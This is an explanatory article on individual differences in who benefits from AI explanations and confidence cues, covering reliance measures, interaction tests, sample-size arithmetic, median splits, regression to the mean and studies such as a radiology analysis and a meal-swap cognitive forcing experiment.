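# Individual differences in who benefits from AI explanations and uncertainty cues

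## Explanations, confidence displays and what it means to benefit from them

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A judge may see a risk score before a bail hearing, and a doctor may see a program's reading of a scan next to the scan itself. The advice is sometimes wrong, so designers often add a cue to help the person judge it. One type of cue is an explanation, which is information about why the system gave this advice, such as the inputs that counted most. Another is a confidence display, a number, word or graphic that shows how likely the advice is to be right.

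Across many experiments, the average gain from cues is small. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people who saw AI advice with an explanation did not make significantly better decisions than people who saw the advice alone. However, these averages combine people who differ in how much they enjoy working through reasons, how easily they read percentages, and whether they know the task well enough to catch a mistake. A user characteristic that changes the size or direction of a cue's effect is called a moderator. *Does More Advice Help?* also notes that some remedies for poor use of AI advice, such as teaching people about AI, worked only for people with certain characteristics.

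### One loan decision, shown five ways

In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan of €15,000, and a loan officer must grant or refuse it. An AI system trained on past loans recommends refusal. The officer's screen could present that recommendation in at least five forms.

| Form | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare advice | Refuse. |
| Confidence score | Refuse (78% confidence). |
| Feature weights | Refuse. Debt relative to income: 0.34 towards refusal. Two late payments last year: 0.21 towards refusal. Nine years with one employer: 0.15 towards approval. |
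| Counterfactual | Refuse. With €4,000 less debt, the recommendation would be to approve. |
| Written rationale | Refuse. The applicant already spends much of her income on debt, and two late payments suggest that she has little room for another instalment. |

If the officer sees just the advice "refuse", she can check it only against her own reading of the file. A confidence score also indicates how likely the advice is to be wrong, but not where the mistake might lie. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 78% confidence are right about 78% of the time. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experiment with 1,626 participants, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that their text classifier produced badly calibrated scores, and they corrected the scores before showing them to anyone.

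Feature weights show how far each input pushed the model towards its answer. LIME, a common method for computing them, makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For a text, the screen usually highlights the influential words. The weights describe only the model, so a large weight on debt means that the model relied on debt, whether or not debt predicts default. A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would flip the advice. It shows the officer how close this applicant came to approval, but not whether the bank's model draws the line between approval and rejection in a sensible place.

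Written rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but their link to the model can be the loosest. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The request already contained the label, so the explanation supports that label whether it is right or wrong. For law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues had one of their team write a supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones.

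Designers can also use other forms, such as similar past cases and short if-then rules, but these five are enough to show how much the reader's task varies between cues.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad

If the system advises refusal and the applicant would have defaulted, the advice is right, and an officer who grants the loan anyway underrelies on the system. If the applicant would have repaid, the advice is wrong, and an officer who refuses the loan overrelies on the system. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

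Reliance is something people do, while trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a count of what people did.

Counting how often people follow the advice also doesn't show whether they benefit from it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe an AI that is right on seven decisions out of ten and a person who follows its advice on seven out of ten. If those are the same seven, the person ends up 100% correct. If the person instead rejects three pieces of good advice and accepts all three pieces of bad advice, they still follow the AI seven times, but their accuracy falls to 40%.

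Researchers disagree about which decisions to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the plain definitions above, and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who object that an officer who already meant to refuse has not relied on the system when it agrees with her. Schemmer and colleagues ask for the user's own answer before showing the advice and count only the cases where the two differ. They then measure how often users who started wrong switch to correct advice, and how often users who started right keep their answer despite wrong advice. The drawback, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, is that people in many real jobs never write down an answer before seeing the advice, and those who do may cling to it.

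### Measuring the benefit

Suppose the AI is right with probability p. Let c be the share of right answers that a user gives when the advice is right, and r the share when the advice is wrong. Then

final accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)·r.

For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate accuracy as the sum of correct acceptances and correct overrides. Let c be the share of correct AI answers that the user accepts, and r the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects. Underreliance lowers c below 1, and overreliance lowers r below 1. With more than two options, r is harder to interpret because a user can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

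The benefit of a cue is the change in accuracy when a designer adds it to the same advice. If the cue changes c by Δc and r by Δr, the benefit is

p·Δc + (1 − p)·Δr.

Measuring the benefit of an explanation requires comparing it with the same advice shown without one. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some had no AI, some saw only a prediction, and some saw a prediction explained by an if-then rule. On the income task, people who saw the explained prediction did clearly better than people with no AI, but their lead over people who saw only the prediction was well within what chance could produce. Without the prediction-only group, the prediction's benefit would have been attributed to the explanation. *Supporting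 Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by showing the prediction and the explanation in stages.

Invented numbers for two users illustrate the formula. An explanation moves user A from c = 0.85 and r = 0.40 to c = 0.88 and r = 0.55. It moves user B from c = 0.90 and r = 0.20 to c = 0.96 and r = 0.12.

| User | Δc | Δr | Benefit at p = 0.50 | Benefit at p = 0.75 | Benefit at p = 0.95 |
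|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.03 | +0.15 | +9.0 points | +6.0 points | +3.6 points |
| B | +0.06 | −0.08 | −1.0 point | +2.5 points | +5.3 points |

With an explanation, user A gets better at spotting bad advice, while user B simply agrees more often. B's overreliance also rises, as B now answers wrongly in 88% of the cases where the advice is wrong, up from 80%. If the AI is right 75% of the time, B's accuracy still rises from 72.5% to 75%, which is what B would score by accepting everything. If the AI is right half the time, B's accuracy falls by one percentage point. The explanation helps B only when the AI's accuracy is above about 57%, and above about 88% it helps B more than A. The same cue can therefore help or harm the same person depending on the AI's accuracy, and upgrading the model can reverse a ranking of users by benefit.

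The example simplifies by holding c and r fixed as p changes, whereas real users adjust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overrelied on a highly skilled AI and underrelied on a less skilled one. The example also uses accuracy, which counts all errors equally, although a bank loses different amounts when it makes a bad loan and when it turns away a good customer.

B's pattern is common in published averages. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where the AI was about as accurate as the participants, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled. On beer reviews, participants who saw only a confidence score reached 89% accuracy, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. The exception was book reviews, where the highlights improved performance by 5% on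 the cases the AI got wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples made people more willing to switch to correct advice than feature weights did, but less able to resist wrong advice than people with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the loss in ability to resist wrong advice could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

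Other results look better, though none matches A. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from an AI set up to be right half the time. Highlighting words in the reviews raised the share of correct switches from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the share of right answers that people kept after wrong advice barely changed (71.9% against 69.5%). The gain in correct switches is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so it needs replicating. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports gains in appropriate reliance of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points from written explanations. But people corrected wrong advice about as often with the explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the study provides no evidence that the text helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

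These are all group averages. An average effect near zero could mean that a cue is useless, or that it helps some people and harms others. Distinguishing these cases requires an interaction test, which checks whether the cue's effect differs between kinds of people. If it does, the cue also changes the gap between them.

### Four steps from cue to decision

Before a cue can improve a decision, the user has to attend to it, understand it, check it against what they know, and act on the result. This sequence is a way of ordering the evidence, not an established theory of how people use cues. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposes a similar two-stage model for advice, in which the advice first has to influence a person at all (activation) and the person then works it into their answer (integration).

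The first step is attending to the explanation. A loan officer with forty files on her desk may read "refuse" and go on to the next file without reading the explanation, and then Δc and Δr are both zero however good the explanation is. The characteristic that matters mainly at this step is need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire.

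Different cues require different skills to understand. The officer needs numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and percentages, to use "78% confidence". She needs some AI literacy, or knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, to use "0.34 towards refusal". Without AI literacy, she may mistake a feature weight for a fact about borrowers.

Checking an explanation depends mostly on domain expertise, meaning knowledge and skill in the task itself. Suppose both late payments fell in the month when the bank changed its payment system. An officer who knows this can discount them, but one who doesn't will find the explanation reasonable. Reading an explanation and checking it may have opposite effects on reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who drew more on the AI's explanations reported relying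 on the system more, while those who drew on the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These correlations are modest (r = .26 for explanations) and don't show whether looking at evidence makes people warier or warier people are more likely to look at it.

Prior attitudes matter most when a person decides how to act. One such attitude is propensity to trust, a person's general readiness to trust automated systems before using a particular one. Another is confidence in one's own judgement. An officer can notice the payment-system problem and still refuse the loan because she assumes the computer has taken it into account.

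These assignments are approximate, because expertise also helps people understand an explanation and AI literacy can affect how much they trust the system. Most experiments record only the final answer, so when a cue doesn't change it, researchers can't tell whether people skipped the cue, misread it or weren't confident enough to act on it.

### From classifiers to language models

Much of the evidence comes from classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few fixed categories, and seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated systems instead of working AI. They also found that researchers have mostly studied the measures of reliance in classification tasks, where the right answer is known and the user accepts or rejects the AI's advice. But people now mostly get AI advice as text from a language model such as ChatGPT. A drafted contract clause or an answer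 to a medical question can be partly right, or right for one reader and useless to another, which makes p, c and r hard to define or measure.

The cues also change with language models, which usually give their reasons in the same fluent prose as their advice, whether or not the user asked for them. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic. If that holds for everyday use, a language model's explanation is easier to attend to and understand than a table of weights, and more of the difference between users should arise when they check the text and decide whether to act on it.

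## How a difference between users is tested

Suppose 200 people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Half of them see only the advice, and the other half also see an explanation. On a questionnaire, 100 people score high on need for cognition and 100 score low, with 50 people in each of the four combinations. Each person's score is the percentage of applications they judge correctly. The averages below are invented.

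| Need for cognition | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72% | 77% | +5 points |
| Low | 68% | 71% | +3 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two benefits:

(77 − 72) − (71 − 68) = 2 points.

Need for cognition moderates the explanation's effect only if the true value of this number differs from zero. An interaction test compares the estimate with its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling a limited number of people. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). In practice, the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

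The high scorers also lead by six points when everyone has the explanation, but they already led by four without it. Comparing how well people perform when they all use AI therefore doesn't show who gained from it. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a pooled analysis, reports that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using AI, after adjustment for scan type. That could be true even if the junior doctors gained far more from AI.

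### Why two separate tests are not enough

Many researchers test the cue's effect within each group and compare whether the results are significant, but this does not test whether the effects differ. Suppose that individual scores in the loan experiment have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of each group's benefit is then √(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 points. The high scorers' benefit is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.01), and the low scorers' benefit is 1.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.13). The difference between the benefits is only 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points (p = 0.48). The experiment therefore gives almost no evidence that explanations have a different effect on people who enjoy thinking.

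Even if the explanation helps both groups by exactly four points, each group's test has roughly a 52% chance of reaching significance. In about half of all such experiments, one group's result will be significant and the other's won't, so a researcher who compares only whether each result is significant would report a moderator that doesn't exist. The interaction test makes that mistake only 5% of the time.

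Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. The problem also arises when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a result with p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with one at p = 0.2, which most would ignore. The two estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

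Even in leading journals, researchers often compare significance levels instead of testing the interaction. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles and found 157 whose authors had reason to compare two effects. In 78 of these, the authors tested the interaction, and in the other 79 they compared significance levels at least once. The interaction would clearly have been significant in about a third of those 79, but the published information is not enough to tell for the rest. The three researchers suspect that some authors compare significance levels because the interaction was not significant.

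### How many people the test needs

The main effect of a cue is its average benefit across everyone. In a balanced experiment with N people, N/2 see the cue and N/2 do not. If individual scores have standard deviation σ, the variance of each half's average is σ²/(N/2). The variances add when one average is subtracted from the other, so

standard error of the main effect = √(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N.

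The interaction uses four averages with N/4 people behind each:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice that of the main effect. An interaction is usually smaller than the main effect, since a cue that helps people in general probably helps most groups to some extent. If it is half as large, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of N, the study then needs 4² = 16 times as many people to test the interaction with the same power. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

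Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. To have 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the threshold of 1.96 plus a margin of 0.84 for bad luck. For a main effect of 0.4σ,

0.4σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√N, so √N = 14 and N = 196.

For an interaction of 0.2σ,

0.2σ = 2.8 × 4σ/√N, so √N = 56 and N = 3,136.

In the loan example, 0.4σ is an average benefit of four points, and 0.2σ is the gap between a benefit of five points and one of three. The number of people depends heavily on how unequal the benefits are:

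| Benefit, group A | Benefit, group B | Average benefit | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +3 points | 4 points | 2 points | 3,136 |
| +6 points | +2 points | 4 points | 4 points | 784 |
| +8 points | 0 points | 4 points | 8 points | 196 |
| +4 points | −4 points | 0 points | 8 points | 196 |

Several readers of Gelman's post asked why he assumed that an interaction is half the size of the main effect. He replied that this is a starting point, and that a treatment that works for one group and not at all for another is much easier to study. Half the main effect is not a useful guess for explanations and confidence displays, because their average benefit is often close to zero. It is better to base the study's size on how large a difference between users would matter in practice. If a two-point difference matters, the study needs about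 3,000 people, whatever the average benefit is. But if a cue helps one large group by four points and harms another by four, the difference is eight points, and a study of 200 would probably detect it.

Some guides give a factor of 4 instead of 16, partly because they use different units. If a researcher codes both variables as −1 and +1, the coefficient for the main effect is half the difference between the groups, and the coefficient for the interaction is a quarter of the difference of differences. An interaction that Gelman describes as half the size of the main effect then has a coefficient a quarter as large as the main effect's. In these units, the tutorial *Interaction analyses* (2019) gives 4 times the sample for an interaction half as large as the main effect and 16 times for one a quarter as large.

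A study of 200 people is plenty to detect the main effect in the example, but the standard error of the interaction is 2.8 points, so a true difference of two points would be significant only about one time in ten. An estimate must reach at least 5.5 points to be significant, nearly three times the true value. In Gelman's simulation of the same situation, the significant estimates were on average more than three times too large. By the same arithmetic, about one in thirty significant estimates would point in the wrong direction. The remaining nine in ten studies would find no significant difference, which is equally uninformative.

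Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers a researcher who finds an effect in one experiment and then looks for a kind of person in whom it disappears. If the first experiment had 80% power and the second has the same number of people in each cell, the second has at most 51% power to detect the difference between the two kinds of people. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the second experiment needs 800 people to match the power of a first experiment with 100.

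### What weakens the test further

These calculations assume that the two groups are the same size and that everyone's group is known without error. Need for cognition and numeracy vary by degree, and questionnaires measure them with error.

Researchers often turn a continuous score into "high" and "low" groups by splitting the sample at the median. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) shows that if the trait and the outcome both follow a normal distribution, the split shrinks their correlation to 0.798 of its true value. This makes the link harder to detect, much as discarding about 36% of the participants would. In the paper's example of 50 people, a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03) fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15) after the split. The same shrinkage applies to a trait's interaction with a randomly assigned cue. A median split also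 treats someone just above the middle as identical to the highest scorer. Because each sample has its own median, the "high" group in one study may resemble the "low" group in another.

A split can also make a weak result look stronger. In simulations with 50 people and a true correlation of 0.10, MacCallum and colleagues found that the split increased the observed correlation in 4,126 of 10,000 samples. A researcher who runs the analysis with and without the split and reports the stronger result will therefore sometimes benefit from chance.

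Iacobucci and colleagues defended median splits in 2015, and McClelland, Lynch and colleagues (2015) replied in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* that the defence contained technical errors. In their rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues argued that splits are acceptable when the independent variables are uncorrelated. An experiment with one trait and a randomly assigned cue meets that condition, because random assignment makes the cue independent of the trait, but splitting the trait still reduces power. The condition fails when a researcher splits two correlated traits, as need for cognition and numeracy plausibly are. MacCallum and colleagues explain that an effect of one trait can then show up as a false effect of the other.

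Short questionnaires cause a similar loss. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If a study would need 1,000 people to detect an interaction with a perfect measure, it needs about 1,430 (1,000/0.70) with a reliability of 0.70, and about 2,240 if the researcher also splits the scores at the median. A reader commenting on Gelman's follow-up post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), adds that the treatment itself can be unreliable. If many participants never read the explanation, the groups being compared differ less than the design assumes.

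Testing many moderators produces false positives. Five traits and four outcomes (such as accuracy, overreliance, underreliance and trust) make 20 interaction tests. If none of the traits matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A Data Colada post suggests that this may be the main reason so many small studies of interactions appear to succeed. When the planned result fails, a researcher can split the sample by one variable after another until a result is significant, then report only that split.

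Floor and ceiling effects can create an interaction even when two groups use the AI equally well. An expert who is right 96% of the time can gain at most four percentage points from any cue. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* includes two radiologists who read lung scans with an AI model. One, with 26 years of experience, improved significantly. The other, with 15 years of experience and a higher starting score, did not, and the researchers suggest a ceiling effect. But with only one radiologist on each side and a separate significance test for each, the study can't establish that they responded differently.

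Whether one group benefits more than another can also depend on the scale used. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave some people an AI assistant and asked everyone to find the cause of a problem. With the assistant, the share who found it rose from 49.5% to 84.1% among less-educated participants and from 64.7% to 88.1% among more-educated participants. A direct test of the interaction showed that the less-educated group gained significantly more, by 11.2 percentage points. But the assistant removed nearly the same share of errors in both groups, 69% in the less-educated group and 66% in the other. The gap in results narrowed, but this doesn't show that less-educated people were better at using the assistant, because they had more errors to remove. The less-educated group also gained 0.38 standard deviations more in writing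 quality and 0.39 more in content, differences large enough for a study of ordinary size to detect.

### 140 radiologists and 15 findings

A 2024 study in Nature Medicine shows these problems among working professionals. It analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, covering 324 patient cases and 15 possible findings, such as fluid around the lung or a rib fracture. Radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100. With AI assistance, the screen also showed the AI's probability for each finding, but no heat maps or written reasons.

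A probability of this type is both advice and a confidence display, so the study can't separate the benefit of the cue from the benefit of the advice. The study is still relevant to moderators because the researchers had to solve the same statistical problem of finding out who benefits.

In one design, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases, half with AI and half without. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 cases under every condition, with two weeks between sessions so that they would remember less. The correct answer for each case was the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist's error was the distance from that average, and the benefit of AI was the error without AI minus the error with it.

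Across all findings, the individual benefits ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points, so some radiologists got worse with AI. The middle half of radiologists fell within a range of 0.797 points. These numbers look small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and nearly all radiologists rate absent findings correctly. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the benefits ranged from −8.9 to 5.6 points. For comparison, the radiologists' errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

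To see how well a perfect predictor would separate the radiologists, the researchers split them by their actual benefit. The better half gained 0.472 points on average and the other half lost 0.357. The researchers then tried to predict benefit from years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. They fitted a model on half of the radiologists, used it to predict who in the other half would benefit more, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.070 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.091. None of the three characteristics predicted benefit on its own either.

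Experience with AI tools seemed to matter for spotting edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs (p = 0.009). But the researchers had tested 15 findings, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for that. In a smaller study of edema alone, experience with AI tools could easily have been published as a moderator.

The intervals around the predicted groups' benefits are wide, roughly 0.3 points on either side. The study therefore rules out that these characteristics capture most of the variation between radiologists, but it could have missed a modest difference. Earlier studies reported links between experience and the effect of AI. The researchers think their larger and more varied sample may explain the disagreement, and that the AI system used may also matter.

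The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered far more than the radiologist's characteristics. When the AI was within 20 points of the specialists' answer, the radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings, their error rose by 16.8 points.

### Regression to the mean

The researchers ran a simple analysis to show that it wrongly supports the plausible idea that weaker radiologists gain more from AI. They compared each radiologist's error without AI with their benefit from it, using all the cases to measure both. The coefficient was 0.357 (p < 0.001), so each extra point of unaided error went with about a third of a point more benefit.

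Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true average error of 10 points, and an AI has no effect on either. Without AI, one happens to get a run of difficult cases and averages an error of 12, while the other gets lucky and averages 8. With AI, both average 10. The unlucky one now appears to have improved by two points and the lucky one to have worsened by two. Unusually bad or good scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

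The same thing can be written as a formula. Let a radiologist's measured error without AI be u = u* + e, where u* is the true level and e is chance. With a for the error with AI, the measured benefit is u − a. The chance term e therefore appears in both the measure of skill and the measure of benefit, and the two correlate even if skill has nothing to do with benefit. In that case the coefficient will be

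Var(e) / (Var(u*) + Var(e)),

which is the share of the variation in unaided scores that comes from chance. If that share were 31%, chance alone would produce the coefficient of 0.309 that the researchers found before they adjusted for measurement error.

To fix this, they measured skill and benefit on separate cases, so that a bad run in one set would not affect the benefit calculated from the other. The coefficient was still positive but no longer significant. The link was significant for three individual findings, but not after correction for 15 tests. The radiologists with the lowest error without AI still had the lowest error with it.

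An experiment on explanations has the same problem if it records people's unaided answers, labels some of them low performers, and then measures how much they improve on the same questions. Using separate questions to label people and to measure their improvement solves this. So does randomly assigning some people to answer the questions twice without seeing an explanation, because people who scored low by chance tend to improve in both groups, and comparing the groups cancels this out.

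### Better designs

Measuring each person both with and without the cue reduces the required sample the most, because stable differences between people cancel out. The interaction is then the difference in average benefit between two groups. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions, the standard deviation of individual benefits is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√N, so detecting the interaction of 0.2σ takes 784 people instead of 3,136. At ρ = 0.75, it takes 392. However, one condition can affect the other, since a person who has learned from explanations what the AI looks for may use that knowledge when the explanations are gone. Randomising the order balances this effect across people but does not remove it.

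A researcher who expects a particular moderator can register the prediction before collecting data. The registration should include the trait, the outcome and the direction, and the sample size should be based on the expected size of the interaction, not the main effect. Gelman criticizes the usual practice, in which researchers design a study for the main effect and look for interactions afterwards. He still wants them to report the interaction estimates with their uncertainty, but not to expect a clear yes or no.

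Researchers should keep the trait as a continuous score rather than split users into groups. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) does this in a study of an AI tool that helps workers write cover letters. The researchers scored how well each worker's letters matched the job before the tool existed, then tested whether the effect of access to the tool varied with that score. Because the score came from earlier letters, one unusually bad letter could not lower both a worker's skill score and the measured outcome. Less skilled writers gained more. This kind of test fits a straight line to the relationship between the trait and the benefit, so researchers should also check for a curve.

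When a trait is continuous, the regression coefficients can be misread. If the model includes an interaction between the cue and the trait, the coefficient for the cue is its effect on a person whose trait score is zero, and there may be no such person. Subtracting the sample average from every trait score makes the coefficient the effect on a person with an average score. Another reader of Gelman's follow-up post describes a hospital study that concluded leadership improved learning from safety incidents, and did so more in small hospitals. However, the study's coefficients implied an effect of about zero in large hospitals.

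Few laboratories can recruit 3,000 people for one experiment, but several could combine their data. This works best with individual records and the same questionnaire in each study. Pooling only the published results is weaker, because a difference between studies can have many causes. In the analysis of fracture readings, the doctors' seniority was not significantly linked to accuracy (p = 0.165) until the analysis adjusted for the type of scan (p = 0.005). Median splits make pooling harder, since they reduce the average effect and exaggerate the differences between studies.

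Shrinkage helps when the aim is to estimate the benefit for each person or small group. The method pulls every estimate towards the overall average, and pulls noisy estimates further. Suppose the average benefit of a cue is 4 points and true benefits vary between people with a standard deviation of 2. One person's measured benefit is 12 points with a standard error of 4. Weighting each number by the precision behind it gives

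(16 × 4 + 4 × 12) / (16 + 4) = 5.6 points.

The researchers in the radiology study used shrinkage before they reported the range of benefits, which would otherwise have been wider. Shrinkage underestimates the benefit for someone who really is exceptional, but it keeps researchers from being misled by the many who only look exceptional.

Machine-learning methods can search many traits at once without a researcher choosing how to group people. A generalised random forest, for example, grows many decision trees that divide people where the treatment's effect seems to differ most. It then estimates the effect for each person from those who most often land in the same branch. *Who Benefits from AI* (2024) used this method to study feedback from an AI system and found that skilled people gained more than less skilled people. The estimates are very precise, but participants chose when to ask for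 feedback, and the more skilled ones may also have been more motivated. The researchers note that the estimates mix the effect of the feedback with such differences. In a separate analysis that accounted for this self-selection, the average effect of the feedback was zero.

Random assignment removes that problem, but the forest still needs a great deal of data. Five traits, each either high or low, make 32 types of person. If 3,136 participants are spread evenly over them, each type has 98 people, 49 of whom see the cue. In the loan example, the standard error of the benefit for one type would be two points, as large as the difference between users that the study was designed to find. A forest reduces this error by pooling data from similar types, but researchers usually set aside part of the sample so that they don't choose the branches and estimate the effects from the same people.

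## Need for cognition and the effort of reading an explanation

In 1982, Cacioppo and Petty published a questionnaire for need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. Two years later, they and Kao shortened it to 18 statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them. One statement, for example, is about preferring complex problems to simple ones. The trait concerns motivation, which is separate from ability, so someone can enjoy difficult problems and still be bad at them.

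Experiments on AI advice often use even shorter versions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used the four statements most closely tied to the trait in the 18-item version, and several later experiments used a six-item version from 2020. Shorter questionnaires are less reliable. If the 18-item version has a reliability of R, a version with n similar items has a reliability of

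nR / (18 + (n − 18)R).

If the 18-item need for cognition scale has a reliability of 0.90, a six-item version has a reliability of 0.75 and a four-item version 0.67. Choosing the best four items, as Buçinca and colleagues did, reduces this loss somewhat. But at a reliability of 0.67, a study needs about 1.5 times as many people to detect a moderator as it would with a perfect measure.

### Why people skip explanations

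Buçinca and colleagues argue that designers expect users to study each explanation and decide whether it makes sense, but that people tend to avoid this effort. Users instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence and follow its advice accordingly.

Skipping an explanation can even do harm. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. For example, a loan officer may see a list of reasons next to "refuse", conclude that the system is thorough, and refuse the loan without reading the list. She will then follow both good and bad advice more often.

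People with a high need for cognition should be less prone to this. Studies of advertising, health communication and web use have found that they look for more information and process it more deeply. People with a low need for cognition rely more on surface cues, such as whether the source is an authority or how attractive the presentation is.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe the decision to read an explanation as weighing effort against benefit. Checking the AI's answer takes more effort than accepting it but may catch a mistake. In five experiments with 731 people, participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where checking an explanation was much less work than solving the maze alone, but made no difference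 in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and people also overrelied less when a correct answer paid more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people differ in how burdensome they find effort, and need for cognition could be one source of this difference. In an invented example, each correct answer earns 12p, the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, and reading the explanation always reveals the right answer. Reading is then worth 3p per question to someone who would otherwise accept the advice. A person who would pay 2p to avoid the effort will read the explanation, and a person who would pay 5p will not. If a clearer layout halves these amounts to 1p and 2.5p, both people read it. If a denser layout doubles them to 4p and 10p, neither does. Need for cognition therefore affects whether people read only when the benefit of reading falls between the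 amounts the two would pay to avoid it.

### The meal experiment

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that users have to think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's quick first judgement. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether cognitive forcing would make people engage with AI explanations.

The analysis included 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten, so a person who guessed would find the main carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and get the whole swap right about 1% of the time.

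A simulated AI recommended ingredient swaps and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main carbohydrate source in the photo, so it recommended replacing another ingredient. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and four possible replacements, with their effects on carbohydrates and flavour. An attentive reader could therefore catch the mistake. If the photo showed a pile of rice and rice was missing from the list, the advice was probably wrong.

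The researchers compared two plain explanation designs and three forcing designs:

- **Explanation:** The advice and explanation appeared immediately.
- **Uncertainty:** The screen also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand:** Users had to click a button to see the advice and explanation.
- **Update:** Users gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer.
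- **Wait:** Users waited 30 seconds for the advice and explanation.

Another condition had no AI. Each participant used two of the designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three where the AI was wrong.

When the AI was wrong, people without AI found the main carbohydrate source in 49% of questions, but people with plain explanations found it in only 8%. With forcing, 27% of the answers were correct. Forcing also reduced the share of answers that followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). Overreliance on the complete swap fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant reduction.

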